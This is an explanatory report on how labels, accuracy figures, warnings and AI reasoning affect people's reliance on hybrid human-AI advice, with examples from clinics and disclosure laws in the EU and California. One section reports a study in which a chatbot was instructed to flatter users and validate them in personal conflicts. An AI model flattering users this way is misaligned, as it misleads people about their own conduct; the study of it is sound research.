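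Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to reduce automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported less automation bias among people who considered themselves accountable. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on their performance. Performance was instead linked to whether pilots felt accountable for how they worked with the automation. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so making others feel accountable would not necessarily change their behaviour.

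Accountability can even increase reliance on an algorithm. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) describes a judge-advisor experiment in which participants estimated the value of a house with advice from an algorithm or an estate agent. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell the house, and others had to report it on a loan application, where they could expect an outsider to question it. When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, those filling in the application gave the algorithm's advice more weight than those deciding whether to sell did.

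Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to a wish to appear objective. In a further experiment, people told to aim for objectivity favoured the algorithm more than people told to aim for accuracy. Someone who has to defend a decision may therefore look for the source that is easiest to defend, which could be an algorithm for a house valuation and a human expert for a sales forecast. Reviewers have more reason to look for errors if they must answer for the result whether they accept or change the advice. The managers who had to justify their decision either way corrected the human expert's poor forecast about twice as much as those who could avoid justifying it.

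Making more corrections helped there because the forecast was bad. The people predicting maths results also made many corrections, but they ended up slightly less accurate than if they had made none.

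## Wording a label: who drafted, who reviewed and who decided

A patient who sees "human + AI" beside a paragraph about acid reflux can't tell whether a doctor wrote it and used software to edit it, or software wrote it and a doctor glanced at it. Small changes in a label's wording can change what readers assume. In the experiment on bad reasoning in online comments, people were far more lenient towards flawed comments labelled "human with AI assistance" than towards those labelled "AI with human assistance".

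The guess matters because these arrangements can differ greatly in quality. A clinic could truthfully put "human + AI" on drafts that a doctor corrects thoroughly and on drafts that a doctor barely reads. It could also use the label for a system whose answers doctors read only in a monthly sample, so every mistake would reach the patient.

The European Commission's official icons for AI content don't show whether anybody checked the result. Its voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) offers free icons with the words "AI generated" or "AI modified", and encourages publishers to add details of what the AI changed. In user tests in several EU countries, icons with explicit wording were clearer to people than those without it.

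### The questions a label must answer

Readers need the answers to five questions to judge how much checking is left for them to do:

- Who produced the first version? People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, so an AI draft that a doctor approves may differ from what the same doctor would have written.
- Who checked it? A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose that a copy editor would miss, so the label should give a name or at least a profession.
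- What did the check cover? A doctor can check the doses in a paragraph about acid reflux without asking whether the patient has acid reflux.
- Who could change it? A reviewer who sees the advice after the patient does can't stop a mistake from reaching the patient.
- Who answers for it? Patients need to know whom to ask about the advice and whom to hold responsible if it harms them.

A label should state who decided separately from who reviewed, because the reviewer may not be the only one responsible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a bill on AI in health care. Under the bill, an organisation that developed or used an AI tool could not avoid liability by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. The bill's author argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems, and that the workers risk being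 blamed when they follow a bad recommendation.

### One vague label, three arrangements

Suppose a clinic labels all its written advice "Prepared by our doctors with AI". In one arrangement, the AI drafts each answer and a doctor reviews it. The clinic could instead write:

> AI drafted this answer. Dr Khan, a family doctor, read it before we sent it and checked the diagnosis and doses against your medical record. She could change or reject any part of it, and she is responsible for the advice.

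The patient can infer that a qualified person read this paragraph and thought the doses were suitable for them. But Dr Khan read the AI's draft first, so the patient can't tell whether she would have reached the same diagnosis by herself.

In another arrangement, the doctor writes the answer and software checks it:

> Dr Khan, a family doctor, wrote this answer. Software then checked the medicines in it against those in your medical record for harmful combinations. Dr Khan decided what to change and is responsible for the advice.

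Here the patient can infer that the doctor made the diagnosis and that the software looked for one kind of mistake. The label doesn't suggest that the software confirmed the diagnosis. If the patient takes something bought without a prescription, it may be missing from their record, so they have good reason to ask about it.

The clinic might also let the AI answer patients directly, while doctors review a sample later:

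> AI wrote and sent this answer. No doctor read it first. Each month, our doctors review one in 50 answers and correct the system if they find mistakes. The clinic is responsible for the advice. You can call the number below to speak to a nurse.

There is a 98% chance that no doctor will read this patient's answer, and if one does, any correction could come too late to help. The monthly review may improve future answers, but the patient should still compare the dose with the medicine's leaflet or call the nurse before acting on this one.

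The clinic needs records to support each of these labels, such as who opened the draft, when, and what they changed. It should also test the labels on both correct and incorrect advice before relying on them, because longer labels give readers more to skip or misunderstand. If there is room for only one sentence, the most useful fact is probably whether a qualified person read the advice before the patient did.

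### Displaying human and AI shares in the news

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, tested several ways to show readers who had done what on a news article. They asked ten designers for ideas, which produced 69 concepts, and built four of them:

- a short text describing what the AI and the journalist had each contributed
- a role-based timeline, with icons of a person and a robot in the order in which they had worked
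- a task-based timeline of five stages of producing an article, with a sparkle symbol to mark AI involvement and details that appeared when the reader hovered over a stage
- a chatbot with a menu of set questions about the AI and the journalist.

The researchers made two versions of each of two BBC articles. For the mainly human version, ChatGPT wrote a headline for the original article and made small changes to its style. For the mainly AI version, ChatGPT wrote the whole article from the headline. Thirty-two people saw all four versions with each of the four disclosure designs, for a total of 16 trials per person. Each time, they read the article first, then saw the disclosure and answered questions about who had contributed what.

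People could usually tell the mainly human articles from the mainly AI ones with any of the designs, but some designs distorted their estimates. With mainly human articles, the role-based timeline made people think the AI had done more. The odds of a rating further towards AI were 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other designs. One participant said the timeline gave the impression of an even split until you read the text. Readers may take a row of icons showing whose turn it was as a measure of how much each contributor did.

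The task-based timeline had the opposite effect on articles produced mainly by AI. It led people to credit humans with a larger contribution than the text or the chatbot did. The evidence for this is weaker, because although Kusters and colleagues report both differences as significant, the 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios include 1, which would mean no difference.

With the role-based timeline, people also thought the AI had been more involved in fact-checking than they did with any other design, for both kinds of article. Neither of the researchers' prompts to ChatGPT had asked it to check facts. Readers who wrongly believe the facts have been checked may see less need to check them, so a label should specify what the check covered.

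The plain text conveyed the specific steps least well, and one participant compared it to a legal disclaimer. The chatbot gave the most detailed information but was the hardest to understand, and its trials took 150 seconds on average, compared with 110 to 116 for the others. The task-based timeline was the most popular, but nine participants didn't notice that they could hover over it for details. If a clinic put "no doctor read this" behind a similar feature, some patients would miss it.

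The experiment measured whether people understood how an article had been made, not whether they noticed errors in it. Eight participants said such disclosures would make them read more critically, while two said they would skim an article faster if they knew AI had written it. These are predictions, and participants saw the disclosure only after reading each article. They also saw every version four times, so they may have remembered who wrote it from an earlier design, which could have made the designs seem more alike than they would to new readers.

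### When AI corrects the adviser

A detailed label may reveal that an AI caught a person's mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested how this affects trust. In their simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some, the plan included an invalid course that the adviser at first missed. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from an AI. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

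Participants who saw the adviser miss the problem trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. The table shows how likely they were to use the adviser again, on a seven-point scale.

| Type of checking | Adviser made no mistake | Adviser made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser only | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Trust in the adviser followed a similar pattern. When the adviser had no AI to consult, trust averaged 85 out of 100 if they made no mistake and 64 if they did. When the adviser could consult one, the averages were 83 and 67.

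People who saw the AI correct a mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who saw it when there was no mistake to correct. Whether the AI worked automatically or on request also made no significant difference to trust in the adviser, the AI or the two as a team.

The effect of a mistake on willingness to return to the adviser did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, although the table shows a smaller fall with automatic checking (0.61 points) than without an AI (1.97 points). With 22 to 29 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from automatic checking.

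The AI was always right when it intervened, and it did not indicate how confident it was. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen its check as a routine step rather than a judgement, which would have given them little reason to trust it more. Their trust might have changed if the AI had sometimes failed or had explained its corrections.

Kim and colleagues infer from the trust ratings that people kept holding the adviser responsible. This is plausible, but they did not ask about responsibility directly. If they are right, patients won't hold the doctor less responsible when a label mentions an AI check. The doctor should therefore have enough time and authority to act on what the AI finds.

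The results also give organisations a reason to leave such details out. If a clinic reveals how its software corrected a doctor, patients may trust that doctor less, even though the final advice is right. Whether the clinic may withhold this information depends partly on the law.

### When the law requires a label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with one, unless this is obvious. Organisations must also disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

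The California Legislature's narrower law, *AB 3030* (2024), covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. Each communication must include a disclaimer that AI generated it, and instructions for contacting a human. According to the bill's digest, reproduced by Plural Policy (2024), the bill exempts communications "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

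The table applies both laws to advice about acid reflux.

| How the advice reaches the reader | EU, Article 50 | California, AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic's chatbot answers a patient directly | Disclosure, unless the use of AI is obvious | Disclaimer and contact instructions |
| A doctor reviews an AI draft and sends it to the patient | No disclosure | No disclaimer |
| A clinic publishes an AI-written article that nobody reviewed | Disclosure | Not covered |
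| A clinic publishes the article after expert review and takes editorial responsibility | No disclosure | Not covered |

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Correcting the grammar, having another AI check the text or approving it at a glance is not enough. If AI makes a substantial change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

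The guidelines also cover services where some replies come from AI and others from staff. The AI's replies need disclosure unless people have properly reviewed and sent them as the main point of contact. This duty remains even if a person could step in, so a chatbot's answers would still need disclosure if a doctor monitored the chatbot but didn't approve them.

Private advice can fall outside the publishing rule even if nobody reviewed it. The Commission gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to alter a text advising a client on regulations. Because the text isn't published, the consultant doesn't have to label it under that rule.

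Organisations that break the disclosure rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies whose AI systems were on the market before August also had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI output. Software can use these marks to detect AI-generated text, but a patient reading a letter wouldn't see them.

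Article 26(11) of the Act separately requires organisations to tell people when an AI system classed as high-risk makes or helps make decisions about them, so involving a human doesn't by itself remove that duty. The high-risk rules have their own start date.

AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. In April 2026, the committee analysis of AB 2575 still listed AB 3030's disclaimer requirement as existing law. California enacted another law on AI in health care on 30 September 2026, described in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), so clinics should check both laws.

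Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions rather than texts. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR's duty to tell people about automated decision-making and explain its logic applies to the same kind of decision. A bank that lets software reject a loan application may therefore have duties that it would not have if an employee genuinely made the decision.

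Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check whether the 2016 text is still current.

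### Advice that arrives without a label

Because of these exemptions, some hybrid advice reaches readers with no sign that AI was involved. Suppose a clinic sends patients 1,000 messages about their health. Doctors write 400, an AI drafts 500 that doctors review before sending, and the AI sends the other 100 without review. The clinic has to label only those 100. A patient who assumed that a doctor wrote every unlabelled message would be wrong about 500 of the 900, or 56%.

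California considered telling patients about both the AI and the reviewer. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of a June 2024 draft of AB 3030 includes a disclaimer for messages generated by AI "and reviewed by a human". The final law exempted messages that a licensed provider had reviewed.

One argument for such exemptions is that they reward organisations for checking. If a clinic had to use the same "AI" label whether or not a doctor read the draft, it would have less reason to pay for the doctor's time. Exemptions also limit the number of labels, and the remaining labels mark text nobody has reviewed. Kusters and colleagues note that people get used to cookie notices on websites, and readers might similarly stop noticing AI labels if nearly every text had one.

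Labels can also mislead readers about reviewed text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), cited by Kusters and colleagues, found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even true ones, because they assumed no human had been involved. That assumption is false for text that an expert has checked. Reis and colleagues likewise found that people rated sound medical advice lower when the label said a doctor had revised an AI's answer than when it named only a doctor.

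One argument against the exemptions is that readers want to know about AI involvement whether or not it affects how accurate they think a text is, according to research that Kusters and colleagues cite. Most readers in a six-country survey also wanted disclosure when AI had produced news with some human oversight. A patient may ask about AI involvement for reasons unrelated to errors, such as wanting to know whether the doctor thought about their case before seeing a suggested answer.

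The exemptions also rely on review being effective, but reviewers can miss errors or approve drafts without reading them closely, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when this happens. The European Commission's Code requires signatories without established editorial procedures to have a review policy and name whoever holds editorial responsibility, but not to document the review of each text. The Commission's guidelines allow a publisher to put the responsible party's contact details in a website's terms and conditions, so a reader can find out whom to complain to without learning that AI was involved or what the reviewer checked.

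California's exemption is looser because it doesn't specify what a provider has to check when reading and reviewing a message. It also removes the duty to explain how to contact a human, though a patient who receives a reviewed message may already know how to reach the doctor.

Readers probably lose little protection against errors when a reviewed text has no plain "AI" label, since such labels haven't been shown to help people tell good advice from bad. The stronger objection to exempting reviewed texts is that readers can't tell a careful review from a careless one, or from no review if an organisation wrongly claims the exemption. Requiring a record of each review would address this more directly than requiring the word "AI" on every text. A clinic that qualifies for the exemption could also use the record to tell patients who drafted the advice and what the doctor checked.

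## Adding accuracy figures and warnings to a label

A patient with acid reflux needs to know how likely the advice is to be wrong, which a source label alone doesn't show. A clinic could add a figure for how often its answers are right, a warning about the AI's faults, or the AI's reasons for a particular answer. Any of these could help the patient spot a mistake, or only make them more or less willing to follow every answer, right or wrong.

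### Showing how often the AI is right

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested accuracy figures on 545 Americans, using transcripts of a 1950s game show. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, but only one was telling the truth. Participants read five transcripts and guessed which contestant it was. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own or switch. Being right could earn them a $3 bonus.

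The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned how many it got right before deciding whether to switch, and the rest learned only that an AI had made the guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy shown? | Own guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
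| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

People who didn't know how poor the 20% AI was were 4.6 percentage points less accurate after its advice than on their own. Those who did know switched less often, and their accuracy barely fell. However, the informed group happened to be less accurate before anyone had heard about the AI, so both groups finished at about 25%. The results for the 40% AI are better evidence that the figure helped, because the informed group's lead grew from 2 points to 6.5.

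Participants expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they saw. Figures of 20% and 40% were below this expectation, so participants switched less, while a figure of 60% matched it and made no significant difference. In the experiment by Cillo and colleagues, accuracy information increased the use of human, algorithmic and hybrid advice, which could happen if people had expected all three to be less accurate than they were told.

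People who knew the figure still underused good advice. Anyone who adopted every guess from the AI that was 60% accurate would have been right 60% of the time, but informed participants reached only 46%. They were overconfident in their own guesses, with an average confidence of about 60% when only 36% of those guesses were right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar shortfall. Its participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but seeing its answers raised their accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%.

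### What an average leaves out

The 20% figure gave participants the same reason to doubt all five guesses, which was useful because four were wrong, but it could not show them which one was right. An average like this can change how much evidence people want before they reject an answer. But Mishra and colleagues point out that people need information that varies from case to case if they are to follow advice in one case and override it in the next.

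The accuracy figures in the game-show experiment were also unrealistically good, because they described exactly the five transcripts each participant saw. A clinic can't provide such figures, since it doesn't know which of today's answers are wrong. The AI was right on 56% of all 132 transcripts in the researchers' collection. Showing that figure to people with the 20% set would have been truthful, but it probably wouldn't have prevented their losses, because it was close to what they already expected.

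A patient can face the same problem. Suppose a clinic's AI gets 95% of its answers right for 900 patients with simple cases, but only 45% right for 100 patients who take several medicines. The clinic can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, even though the AI gives wrong answers to 55% of the patients who take several medicines.

The clinic could publish a separate figure for these patients, but it would need enough cases to calculate one. If an audit checked 20 of their answers and found nine right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%.

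### Showing confidence in each answer

A confidence score varies from case to case, so in principle it could help people find the errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence led people to match their trust to that confidence but didn't improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when the AI was equally confident in both. The score may also be unreliable, because language models often overstate their confidence when asked for it.

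People may also resist a confident AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which people's judgements generally moved further from those of a low-accuracy AI as its confidence rose. Some of this may be arithmetic, since a person who stays near the middle of a scale is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But readers who use the AI's confidence as a guide will be misled if it has little to do with whether the AI is right.

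### Warning people about flattery

A warning describes a fault in the source without giving a number. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Its 2,610 participants consulted a version of GPT-4o about a personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

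One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the whole conversation, with one of three messages:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- a statement that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The basic AI notice had no more effect than no label on any measure. Both stronger warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11). People who saw these warnings also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again, but they felt just as understood and validated by it.

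The warnings had less effect on what people concluded about their conflict. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations under the two stronger warnings, but neither drop was statistically significant. Their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The 95% confidence intervals for the stronger warnings' effects on people's belief that they were right include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment did not rule out an effect large enough to matter. That belief also fell nearly as much as trust in the chatbot's performance, where the drop was statistically significant. The warnings didn't reliably protect people, but they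 may still have had some effect.

The researchers suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users but assume they would notice if it flattered them.

Because the chatbot took the user's side in every conversation, the experiment couldn't test whether participants could tell when its support was justified. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a warning that made everyone doubt themselves would have misled those people.

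*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and behaviour for an interface that linked claims in AI answers about academic research to their supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the interface, but did not rely on the AI significantly less. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

### Asking people to stay sceptical

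Peters and Scharlau tested a more direct instruction in four experiments with a total of 131 people. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and later with advice that supposedly came from an AI. About 80% of the advice was right overall, but accuracy fell to 45% at one point before recovering.

All participants read that the AI performed well but could make errors. Half also read that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

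| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Gain in performance from right advice | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Loss in performance from wrong advice | 0.68 | 0.64 |

In the last two rows, d' measures how well people classified the images, not how well they separated right advice from wrong. People given the sceptical instruction gained slightly less from right advice, a statistically clear difference. Wrong advice also harmed them less, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

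Peters and Scharlau state in their abstract that the sceptical instruction worsened performance. Their discussion instead describes no change with a slight tendency to worsen, which fits the data better. The overall improvement from advice was 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. In one of the four experiments, the instruction appeared to help.

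Participants' answers about trust suggest why general scepticism has limited value. Those who trusted the AI more gained more from its right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from its wrong advice (0.39). Lowering their trust would probably reduce both the gains and the losses, and most of the advice was right.

In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to create an error as to correct one. A warning that led to more overrides, with the same proportion mistaken, would have lowered their accuracy.

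The timing of a warning might matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction only once, before the task. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. But the flattery warnings also stayed on the screen, so keeping a warning visible is not enough.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

An AI's reasons differ from one answer to the next, which gives readers something to check. But they can also be persuasive when the AI has missed something important. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

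Participants made 40 hiring decisions. They answered before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and were paid for accuracy. In the first 20 decisions, both they and the AI had each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

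Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw one line of the AI's reasoning, or three that reached the same conclusion.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, first half | Agreed with the AI, second half | Gain in accuracy from first half to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

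Everyone agreed with the AI less and became more accurate once they had information it lacked. But people who saw the AI's reasoning kept its recommendation more often and improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people rely less on their own knowledge. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because participants had to reach their own answer before seeing the AI's.

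The last column probably overstates the loss in final accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was sensible. The groups shown reasoning therefore started from a higher level, so their later gain would be smaller even if they used the personality rating as well as the other groups did.

A patient who takes a blood thinner is in much the same position as these hiring managers if the AI hasn't seen the patient's list of medicines. A fluent explanation of why a tablet suits acid reflux could lead the patient to give too little weight to the blood thinner, which the AI doesn't know about. The clinic could tell the patient what the AI didn't know, but the hiring managers knew what their AI was missing and its reasoning still influenced them.

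### Giving arguments against the answer

Palod and colleagues used university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry to compare several kinds of reasons. Their participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
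|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The d' values are calculated from the other two columns. In Palod and colleagues' figures, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, which gives a d' at least as high as for the arguments for and against. These figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while full reasoning made people accept answers whether or not they were right.

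People who saw arguments on both sides may have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was about 15 percentage points wider than among people who saw only the answer, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −5 to 34 points. Both groups accepted 57.3% of all answers, so any improvement did not come from a greater willingness to accept.

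Sources may be more useful than explanations because readers can check them. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

### What to add, and when

| Addition | Trust | Reliance | Telling right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure lower than people expect | Not measured | Fell | Not tested directly |
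| Accuracy figure that matches expectations | Not measured | No clear change | Not tested directly |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI | No clear change | No clear change | Not tested |
| Warning about flattery | Fell slightly | No clear change | Not tested |
| Instruction to stay sceptical | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI's reasoning, in hiring | Measured only as agreement | Rose | People used their own knowledge less |
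| AI's reasoning, on exam problems | Unclear | Rose for right answers | Possibly improved |
| Arguments for and against | Unclear | No change overall | Possibly improved |

Whether to add a warning depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers are right, and a warning makes readers reject ten more of them regardless of quality. On average, they avoid one wrong answer and lose nine right ones. The warning does more good than harm if following a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is not the case for advice about which pillow might ease acid reflux at night.

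For low-stakes advice, a plain source label with an honest accuracy figure is usually enough. The figure is most useful when the AI is less accurate than people assume, and it should cover cases like the reader's. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is easy to add, but a clinic shouldn't rely on it to change what patients do.

For high-stakes advice, readers need help with the particular answer. The clinic could state what the AI didn't know and what to do about it:

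> AI wrote this answer without seeing your list of medicines. If you take a blood thinner, speak to a pharmacist before you start these tablets.

This wording identifies the patients most at risk and sends them to someone who can find the error. Nobody has tested it, so the clinic should check whether patients on blood thinners call the pharmacist and whether other patients needlessly delay treatment.

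High stakes alone won't make people careful enough. In an experiment with 876 participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points without incentives and by about 13 points with rewards and penalties for accuracy. The advice also made people much less likely to answer "I don't know", and the incentives did not significantly change this effect.

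Where a mistake could cause serious harm, the tie-breaking rule studied by Berger and colleagues is safer. Under this rule, one doctor judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and a second doctor decides if the first doctor and the AI disagree. In their model, when the person is accurate and the AI is not, ordinary AI advice matches this rule only if the person is generally sceptical of the AI but recognises the rare cases in which it is right and they are wrong. An accuracy figure or a warning can encourage scepticism, but recognising those cases takes medical knowledge.
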